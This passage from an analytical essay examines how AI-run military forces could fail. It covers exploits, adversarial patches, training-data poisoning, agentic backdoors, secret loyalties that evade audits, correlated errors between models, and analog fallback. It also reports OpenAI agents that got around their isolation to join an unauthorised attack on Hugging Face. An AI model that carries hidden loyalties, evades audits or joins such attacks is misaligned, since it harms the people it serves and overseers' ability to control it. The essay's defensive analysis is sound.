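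RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that Caine claimed a longer role for cyber operations, continuing through the first 57 hours. The two accounts are compatible if the later operations achieved less. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that hacked traffic cameras in Tehran had helped show where senior officials would be, but that such information loses value once bombing starts and people change their routines.

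These effects can last longer if the attacker destroys data. In June 2019 Cyber Command wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. About ten weeks later, Iran was still trying to recover the data and restart some military communications networks, according to US officials in a New York Times report summarised in JNS's *US cyberattack hurt Iranian capability to target oil tankers in Persian Gulf*.

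CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* argues that cyber capabilities give an incremental rather than revolutionary advantage in war. That fits forces made up mostly of people, who can use a telephone or fire a missile on standing orders when the network is down. It may not hold for a force of machines that cannot act without the network. Such a force could lose a war in the hours that a cyberattack lasts, especially if enemy aircraft are already on the way.

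### Why attackers keep exploits in reserve

An attacker who uses an exploit, or proves that he has one, usually reveals what it is. Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران*, an Arabic essay on the war with Iran, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where a single photograph of a warhead can deter an enemy.

Using an exploit can also end a valuable source of intelligence. If Israel had shut down Tehran's traffic cameras, it could no longer have watched through them. Spies who have access to an enemy's drones may likewise choose to watch the drones' video for years rather than ground them for one day.

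Waiting has a cost, because the owner may repair the flaw first. Let w be the chance each year that the war for which the attacker is saving the exploit begins, and d the chance in a peaceful year that the flaw disappears. The chance that the exploit still works when the war comes is

w / (1 − (1 − w)(1 − d))

With w at 5% and d at 20%, this is about 21%. A state that saves an exploit under these conditions will probably never use it. An exploit may still be worth saving if it would decide a war, and a state can save several.

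An enemy's suspicion can force an attacker to decide early whether to strike. Israel reportedly set off the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. It had supplied the booby-trapped walkie-talkies years earlier but had not detonated them until then.

The public record shows little about what states could do, because it includes only operations that were carried out and detected. No known operation has captured a fleet of armed machines, but that is weak evidence that capture is impossible, since until recently hardly any army had a fleet worth capturing.

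### Cheaper flaws

AI models that find software flaws change both sides of this calculation. A recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on WIRED and the Guardian, reports that people had identified some of the underlying bugs in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. By early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif had built working exploits, partly with AI.

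Wiz, a security company that Google owns, found the flaws independently. It said that one researcher using AI had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*. Wiz had a commercial interest in this claim because it sells security and the models it used included Google's Gemini. Calif's Ryan Austin was more cautious and said that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

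If Wiz's figure is even roughly right, attacks would be profitable against much smaller fleets. In an earlier example, a flaw cost $1 million to find and each disabled drone was worth $1,000 to the attacker, so an attack was profitable only against a fleet of more than 1,000. If the $1 million pays five experts for four months, it buys about 87 weeks of expert work. A flaw that took one week to find would cost about $11,500, and an attack would be profitable against a fleet of 12. Splitting 10,000 drones among ten unrelated designs would no longer deter the attacker, who could find a flaw in each design for a total of $115,000 and disable $10 million worth of drones. The split would still help if the attacker could not find all ten flaws or use them on the same day.

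Unlike PHP's code, a missile battery's code is not public, so an attacker may first have to capture or buy a machine to obtain it, and then needs a way to reach the other machines. AI makes the work between these two steps easier, but the steps may still require spies or soldiers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that the newest models were ahead of earlier trends on hacking tasks they do without human help. If that progress continues, flaws will keep getting easier to find.

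### Faster repair, and its own risks

Owners can use the same models to find flaws first. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. This is uncertain because, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*, Amazon had detected attempted attacks before the public announcement and did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws.

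Several teams with similar AI tools found the same flaws within a few months. A saved exploit is therefore less likely to keep working, because others are more likely to find the flaw and the software's owner is more likely to repair it. If AI raised the yearly chance of losing an exploit from 20% to 80%, the chance that it would still work when war came would fall from 21% to about 6%. States might respond by using exploits sooner, which would make crises more dangerous. They might also keep using AI to find replacements.

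Finding a flaw is only the start of a repair. The PHP project released its patches on 21 October, more than two months after Calif had built its exploits. The security company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the announcement, and the count soon reached millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. The PHP Foundation said it knew of no successful attack, but Amazon said attackers were widely exploiting the flaw. Cloudflare then warned of a related flaw that affected even fully patched versions.

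Installing the PHP patches could itself take a network down. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had joined other agencies in urging everyone to patch immediately. Four weeks later, on 17 November, its internal network for sharing classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff installed the patches, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

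One urgent repair took down a shared network at the NSA, an organisation with exceptional expertise in computer security. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Officials said it was not an attack, and the NSA said its most important work had continued.

An army that learns of such a flaw in its drones would have to choose between releasing the fix in stages and releasing it quickly. A staged release takes days, while attackers may need less than an hour, but a fast release could ground every drone. The agencies advised organisations that could not install the PHP patches to take their systems offline, which would also halt a security force.

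## Attacks on the AI model that every unit runs

Programmers could at least find the faulty lines of PHP and rewrite them, but a trained AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusted until the model gave good answers on its training examples. Usually no single weight stands for "tank" or "hold fire". If a model overlooks every lorry with a certain pattern on its roof, engineers can't look up the reason and correct it. They have to train the model further, then check that the mistake has gone and that the extra training has not made the model worse at something else.

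An attacker can look for mistakes that every copy of the model already makes, or tamper with its training to add new ones.

### Patterns that fool a camera

A drone can pick out people and vehicles with an object detector, a model that scores how likely each part of a picture is to contain an object. Printed patterns that look meaningless to a person can lower that score so far that the detector misses a car. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested such patterns on a model that detects cars in aerial images. In simulation, the best placement of the pattern cut the score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a different placement worked better and cut the score by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

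The test favoured the attacker because Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. But an enemy who captures one drone may be able to copy its detector, and might not need to. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns developed against two detectors also badly degraded detectors that weren't used to develop them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports similar results for pedestrian detectors, even between quite different designs.

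A pattern affects only the drones that view it, and they do so from different heights and angles and in different light. Suppose a pattern hides a lorry from a drone 30% of the time, and five drones with the same model fly past from different directions. If the misses are independent, all five drones miss the lorry only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. Varied viewpoints can therefore partly make up for the lack of variety in the models.

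They make things worse if the pattern creates a false target. Suppose it makes a school bus look like a rocket launcher, again 30% of the time, and each drone may fire without asking. The chance that at least one of the five attacks the bus is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The bus is hypothetical, since Woo and Lee tested only hiding.

### Triggers planted in training data

Language models learn largely from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can post documents that teach a model to react to a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Developers who train on these documents unknowingly give the model this reaction, which is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

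*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, as earlier studies had assumed. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

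In a security force, this backdoor would cause a stoppage, because a dispatch system that produces gibberish is useless. Anthropic stresses that the study used simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

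Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor and also put their models through the later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent would run a program from the attacker, who could change it at any time and so, in effect, capture the agent. The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own computer could supply.

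When the trigger was present, the largest poisoned agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. Without the trigger, poisoned agents gave it in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did ordinary tasks as well as clean agents. The risk could be much lower for a fleet that meets the trigger only once, because 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a chance of just 8% on a single try. In that case, about 80 of 1,000 agents would act on the first encounter, and most of the rest would probably follow if they kept meeting the trigger.

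This attack also took far more poisoned documents, about 500,000. In another test, Hu and colleagues used an artificial trigger and cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. The trigger's success rate then fell from 20% to 1.4%, in a single training run. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents an attacker would need to capture an agent.

It is uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the file path, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison that made models favour one name over another. After later training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a general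 bias shows up in everyday answers, where later training can correct it, while a trigger such as the file path may never come up. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than any of these.

A trigger could reach a whole force at once if someone put it in a message that every unit reads. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, compares this to Order 66, the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against the people it was protecting. He found experiments or incidents for the separate steps, but no public case up to 5 August 2026 of the full sequence from a dormant trigger to mass destruction. He also notes that the damage depends on what the surrounding software allows. An agent that can only draft text cannot delete files or fire a weapon.

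The danger is probably greater for the language models in headquarters and dispatch centres than for the detectors on drones. Makers often train detectors on labelled pictures they collected for the purpose, so an attacker might need an insider or a compromised supplier to poison them. Detectors also take only pictures as input, so a phrase in a radio message would not trigger them.

### Models with a hidden master

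The backdoors in these experiments link a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A model with a secret loyalty favours one person or group in whatever way suits the situation, while appearing to work normally. The Forethought report on coups treats such loyalties as a serious danger, but when it appeared nobody had built a model with a secret loyalty to test how easily inspectors could find it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first such models, in a limited form, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained an open model in three sizes to encourage users who already held certain extreme views to act on those views when doing so would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most one in 100 conversations when a different politician stood to benefit.

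Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, without looking at the weights or the training data. They used five techniques on seven versions of the model and varied how much the questioner knew. Questioners who did not know the politician's name found nothing in 3,150 answers, even when they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When questioners knew the name, the best result for any technique on any version was 17%. An automated auditing agent did little better unless it knew both the name and the kind of user.

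An inspector could instead work through a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions. With 100 of each and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take 200,000 conversations, which would cost $200,000 at a dollar per conversation. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive, but an army could easily afford it for a model that runs all its machines. The harder problem is that the list may leave out the right person or condition.

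Screening the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random samples from each of several datasets and rated how worrying each sample was. When one eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated samples was. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation. The poisoned samples encouraged extreme acts, which probably made them easy to spot. A disloyal supplier might also not hand over the real data.

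*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of how well inspectors find hidden objectives. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed when asked. One of these behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the most useful of a dozen additional tools, it succeeded in 58.0%.

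Even the 58% success rate is generous, because the investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the test can't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour and learned to conceal it. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some models, but on average they slightly reduced success on those trained most strongly against confessing.

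An army that runs a single model needs only one audit, so it can spend far more on that audit than anyone could spend on vetting each soldier. But if the auditors miss a secret loyalty in the model, every unit that runs the model will share that loyalty.

### Repairing the model

The quickest way to change the weights is to train the existing model a little more on corrected examples. Engineers could show a detector thousands of pictures of lorries with the deceptive pattern, labelled as lorries. This might take hours or days. An enemy can then design a new pattern against the corrected detector. Extra training may also make a backdoor harder to find, since Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier experiment in which training against a backdoor could teach a model to hide it rather than remove it.

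A more thorough repair is to filter the poison out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. The filter has to catch almost all of the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and the attacker has planted 10,000, a filter that finds 97% of them leaves 300, which is still enough. Developers can discard some harmless text along with the poison, which makes filtering easier. Once they know the trigger, they can also search for it. But Hu and colleagues warn that searching may not help much when the poison reads like ordinary prose and the trigger is a common expression.

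There seem to be no published figures for how long a security force would need to repair its model. The computing time, at least, is possible to estimate. By a common rule of thumb,

calculations needed ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²² calculations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,000 chips would need about 14 hours. A very large model might require 5,000 times as many calculations, which would keep 50,000 chips busy for about two months.

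The rest of the work could easily take longer, because somebody has to notice the fault and find its cause, and the new model then has to go through later training, testing and a staged rollout. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file after 78 minutes because engineers knew which file was causing the crashes. A developer whose model has attacked the wrong people may not know whether the cause was a pattern designed to fool it, a planted trigger or an ordinary error.

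Reverting to an older model is faster, because the army only has to install weights it already has. This works if the flaw arrived recently, for instance through a tampered update, but not if the poisoned pages had been on the web for years and the older model was trained on them too. Reverting may also fail against deceptive patterns. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* found that patterns carried over between successive versions of the same detector.

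Matsuoka adds that the harmful instruction may instead be hidden in the notes, stored documents and settings that AI agents keep, where it survives a change of model. Restoring a backup could bring it back, and cleaned agents could pick it up again from others. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of two groups of agents in which the infection would die out if they were separate, but grows by about 9% per round because they infect each other. Isolating them and limiting what they store makes each round of infection 38% the size of the one before. An army would therefore have to keep its agents apart while it repaired them.

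An army can limit what the model can do until the repair is finished. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, or asking a person to confirm the risky ones. These checks can be ordinary software outside the model, which a programmer can correct the same day. A simple rule can stop a drone from firing inside a city, whatever the model outputs. But such a rule can't distinguish a rifle from a rake, and having the same model check the image again would add little.

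## Whether different models and suppliers fail independently

An army that cannot make one model flawless can use design diversity, which means building the same function in several different ways, and hope that the versions have different flaws. It could install three programs in every drone and have them vote, so that two correct programs outvote one that is wrong. It could also keep one program per drone but buy the drones from three suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's program affects only a third of the force. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends using several suppliers so that someone who corrupts one AI project does not control the whole force.

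Voting and splitting orders among suppliers both depend on the programs failing on different occasions. If all three programs misread a picture in the same way, the vote will be wrong, and a force with three suppliers will make the same mistake as a force with one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together in about three runs in a million. Having such programs vote on a result is called N-version programming, which researchers first proposed in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). By the mid-1980s, two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden turned red if their two programs gave different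 results.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both systems and reports the first rigorous test of the assumption behind them. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile defence. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a reference program.

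Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests as many as eight failed together, which independent programs this reliable would practically never do in a million attempts. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the experiment's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (he misdates the experiment to 2002). In a questionnaire, the students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

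Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment used students and one small program, which is a narrow basis for a general law. But Knight and Leveson also cite a report that supports the result, which found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe.

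### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students did not copy from one another, so something else must have linked their mistakes. The usual explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are harder than others, and the same ones are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this idea and applies it to AI.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs that different people write separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

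chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it can't be negative. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, separate programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers have never met.

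Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of those and never fails on the rest. It fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two such programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A vote among three programs usefully cuts the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.028%, but with independent failures the rate would have dropped to 0.0003%.

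For two different methods, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If a camera struggles at night and a heat sensor struggles on hot afternoons, they will seldom fail together, and can do so even less often than independence predicts. Ghanem credits this result to Littlewood and Miller. It suggests that an army should look for suppliers whose systems struggle under different conditions, which separate ownership may not ensure.

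### The experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, including products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and then underwent a million more.

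More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of these joint failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification required the programs to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that covers them, for example when the points lie almost in a straight line.

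This mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, so a program with it had only about an 8% chance of failing any of the 200 entry tests. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs shared it. Changing the supplier gave little protection. Of the pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence that voting among AI-written programs is worthwhile.

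A single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the same counts imply that voting would have reduced the average only from about 173 to 123. Voting was therefore mainly useful for overruling one unusually bad program. It did not correct the geometrical mistake in groups where two or three members shared it. In about a quarter of all groups, two programs with the mistake outvoted a third without it.

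None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A buyer who had picked one of those would have done better than the average buyer with three programs, much as defenders of a single well-guarded system argued in 2003. But all 48 programs had passed their entry tests, so the buyer would have needed luck or far more testing to pick one that would not fail.

### How alike AI models err

Those experiments concern ordinary programs, whoever wrote them. If a drone uses an AI model to recognise targets, the mistakes that matter are the model's own. Researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes, mostly by studying language models.

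In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of small language models bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Copies of one model can answer differently because a language model generates its words partly at random, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of units, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. The correlation between different families of models was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters from different families equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

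Some of the similarity comes from a late stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, this step raised the correlation between copies of a small version from 0.56 to 0.80, and between copies of a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. Most commercial assistants go through some training of this kind.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 real forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. He cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison makes people look somewhat more independent than they are, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong together, which by itself correlates their errors, and the human figures come from other studies that used different questions.

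| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Small models of different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Models from three leading companies | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| People | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 10 to 3.3 |

The last two columns apply the formula to the measured correlations. They show that people are also far from independent, although a large group of people probably contains more separate opinions than a large group of models.

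To find out what makes models err alike, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Having the same maker added only about two percentage points to this figure, and about seven on a second set of questions. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An army that bought both models as a precaution would have got nearly the same mistakes from each.

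Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. After correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, they found that the models' mistakes grew more alike as ability rose. The trend was only slightly stronger on harder questions, so the Eckhardt-Lee idea can't be the whole explanation. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are plausible causes, but nobody has separated their effects.

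They also found that a model asked to grade other models gives higher marks to those that make mistakes like its own. This matters to any army that plans to have one supplier's model check another's.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared models' decisions instead of their answers. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and set aside the trades explained by each model's response to a wrong price, because those trades help to correct the price. The remaining trades, which could together push a market in the wrong direction, were more alike between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, too few to show that the provider is irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues found a small effect in a much larger sample.

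### From exam questions to machines in the field

None of these studies tested a weapon. Most used written multiple-choice questions, while a drone has to interpret moving images in bad light. The deceptive patterns that carried over from one detector to another suggest that image models also share blind spots, but an army cannot infer from this how correlated its own machines' failures would be.

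The tests may also exaggerate how alike accurate models are. If the answer key to a question is wrong, good models that answer it correctly are all marked wrong, which counts as a shared mistake. But most of the models tested are small or superseded. If more capable models still tend to be more alike, the leading models of late 2026 could be more alike than those tested.

Another difference is that researchers put the same question to every model, whereas drones in different places see different things. A blind spot shared by several models causes a force-wide failure only if all the drones receive the difficult input at once, for example because the enemy adopts a new uniform or a false intelligence report goes out to the whole force.

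In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, correlation among AI traders was harmless, even helpful, until the information they shared was wrong. The AI traders normally brought prices closer to the true value, and prices came closer still when there were more of them. The researchers then simulated something like a false report by showing every trader the same eight comments, which falsely claimed that the asset was overvalued. When all the traders were AI and some of these comments appeared in every round, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as when uninformed traders set them at random. Each simulated market used a single AI model, so the result does not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false comments.

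The correlations also cover only wrong answers, so an army can learn something from them about wrongful action but almost nothing about stoppage or capture. Two models can make the same mistakes and still have separate update servers, signing keys and engineers. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Macs or Linux machines, even those used for the same office work as the Windows machines it crashed.

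### Agents that did not all join

Copies of a model do not always act the same way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), only about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board (about 58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's invitation.

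The proportion that joined the attack looks much higher among agents that had the same opportunity. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. Many of the agents outside this group may not have been active at the right time. The agents ran on more than one model, so they were not all copies of each other.

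Because the agents exchanged messages, the case can't show how similarly they would have behaved in isolation. METR found that they joined partly because they wanted to help their "peers", so this was at least partly a cascade. For an army, this suggests that separating agents matters as well as varying them. The developers here had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way around it.

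Begin and colleagues provide better evidence that copies can diverge. When they gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation of errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. The roles provided almost as much variety as a second family of models did, and assigning them costs almost nothing. But the copies still have the same weights, so different instructions would probably not help against a planted trigger that works whatever role the model is playing.

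### What variety costs

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code points out that language models have greatly reduced this cost, which explains the renewed interest in using multiple versions. But writing them is only part of the expense, because somebody must also test, patch and guard each version for as long as the army uses it.

More code can give an attacker more ways in. Suppose each of three programs has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an enemy can use. The chance that at least one does is 27%. If all three run on the same computer, and breaking into one gives access to the whole machine, the drone is easier to capture than one running a single program. If engineers isolate the programs so that the enemy must control two to win the vote, the chance falls to 2.8%. The benefit therefore depends on how well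 the programs are isolated and on the vote counter, which is the same in every drone of that type.

To work together, machines from different suppliers also need a common format for maps, orders and the positions of friendly troops, and often a program that translates between the suppliers' formats. An error in that program reaches every supplier's machines, and so does an error in the army's own requirements. If the army's list of enemy vehicles wrongly includes a type of ambulance, honest suppliers will all build systems that attack it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some of the failures came from an ambiguous passage in the specification.

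An army may also have to accept weaker models for the sake of variety. If two models each err with probability p, and the correlation of their errors is r, they err together with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the best model errs 2% of the time, and three others err 5% of the time. If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be wrong in 0.7% of cases, well below the best model's rate. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, any two of them err together in 2.15% of cases, and the vote is wrong at least that often. The army would then make fewer wrong decisions with the best model alone. The most accurate models also tend to be the most alike, which makes it hard to get both accuracy and independence.

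Systems that an army buys from different suppliers may still not fail independently. Ghanem lists what two AI products can share: training data, a parent model, training methods, software tools, the method of checking results and the standard they are checked against. Choosing a different vendor changes the training methods and sometimes the parent model, but it usually leaves much of the training data the same. Two vendors may even have adapted the same licensed model. Several suppliers may also use the same chips, radios and satellite links.

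### What the rule of several suppliers can do

Forethought proposed its rule mainly to prevent coups, and the case for it is stronger for that purpose than the error correlations suggest. If an insider builds a secret loyalty into one company's model, a rival's model won't have it just because the two make similar errors, such as mistaking rakes for rifles. To put the loyalty in every company's model, the conspirators would have to recruit someone at each company or work through something the companies share.

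A force with more suppliers is harder to take over by capturing one supplier's machines. The attacker outnumbers the rest of the force when he controls more machines than are still working against him. If two suppliers each provide half the machines, an attacker who captures one half needs to disable only a few machines in the other. With three equal suppliers, he must disable more than half of the remaining machines, and with five, more than three quarters. These figures assume machines of equal strength and no human troops. They suggest that two suppliers are too few and that giving one company most of the force defeats the purpose of the rule.

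Human forces that counterbalance each other can resent a better-funded rival. Splitting a robot force this way also avoids that problem, but the robots' makers might still resent a rival, and a company that expects to lose its contract could have a reason to help a usurper.

The rule should also work fairly well against accidental stoppages. A bad update or a stolen key usually affects one organisation first, and separate companies with separate servers contain the damage. The protection is weaker against an enemy who looks for a flaw in each system, particularly if AI has made flaws easy to find. It is weaker still if the contractors rely on AI to write their software, even if they use different models. In the repeated missile-defence experiment, agents from different companies made the same geometrical mistake.

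The rule offers the least protection against wrongful action, because dividing an order among several makers does not remove any blind spot their models share. Adding a different method of checking is likely to help more than adding another supplier. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of error they cover, because they do not learn from the same data as the model. For instance, a drone could have an ordinary program that compares its position with a map of hospitals before it fires. That check would catch an attack on a hospital but not an attack on a farmer in a field.

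Buyers can measure whether systems fail independently instead of inferring it from the number of companies. Ghanem proposes comparing how often two systems fail together with how often they would be expected to if their failures were independent. If one detector misses 2% of test vehicles and another misses 3%, independent detectors would be expected to miss the same 60 vehicles out of 100,000. If both miss the same 600, they fail together ten times as often as expected, and the second contract adds much less protection than it seems to.

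Such a test reveals frequent joint failures but not very rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. A joint failure that occurs once in 100 million cases will probably not appear among 100,000 test images. But an enemy who discovers its cause could trigger it at will.

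## Human and analog fallback

Fallback capacity means people, skills and simple equipment that can take over when an automated force fails. Simple equipment is useful because machines from rival suppliers may share software flaws that nobody finds until an enemy does, while a hand-operated switch has no software. The fallback works only if somebody notices the failure, the replacement starts before serious harm occurs, and whatever took down the machines can't disable the replacement too.

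A hacked machine may keep reporting that all is well, which makes the problem harder to notice than a stoppage. Stuxnet replayed normal readings to the operators at Natanz while it wrecked their centrifuges. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, recommends analog equipment partly for this reason. In an interview summarised by ExecutiveGov, he argued that an analog system that at least shows what is happening prevents an attacker from controlling both the machinery and the owner's view of it.

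The time available to switch to a fallback also varies. Households can wait six hours for power to return, while an air defence battery's crew may have a minute to act.

### Closing the breakers by hand

The best-documented case is a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity companies. At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at one of them saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

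The attackers had also planned to obstruct the response. They overwrote the software in the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers and disrupted the telephones by scheduling backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded one company's call centre with calls, putting it out of action for three hours.

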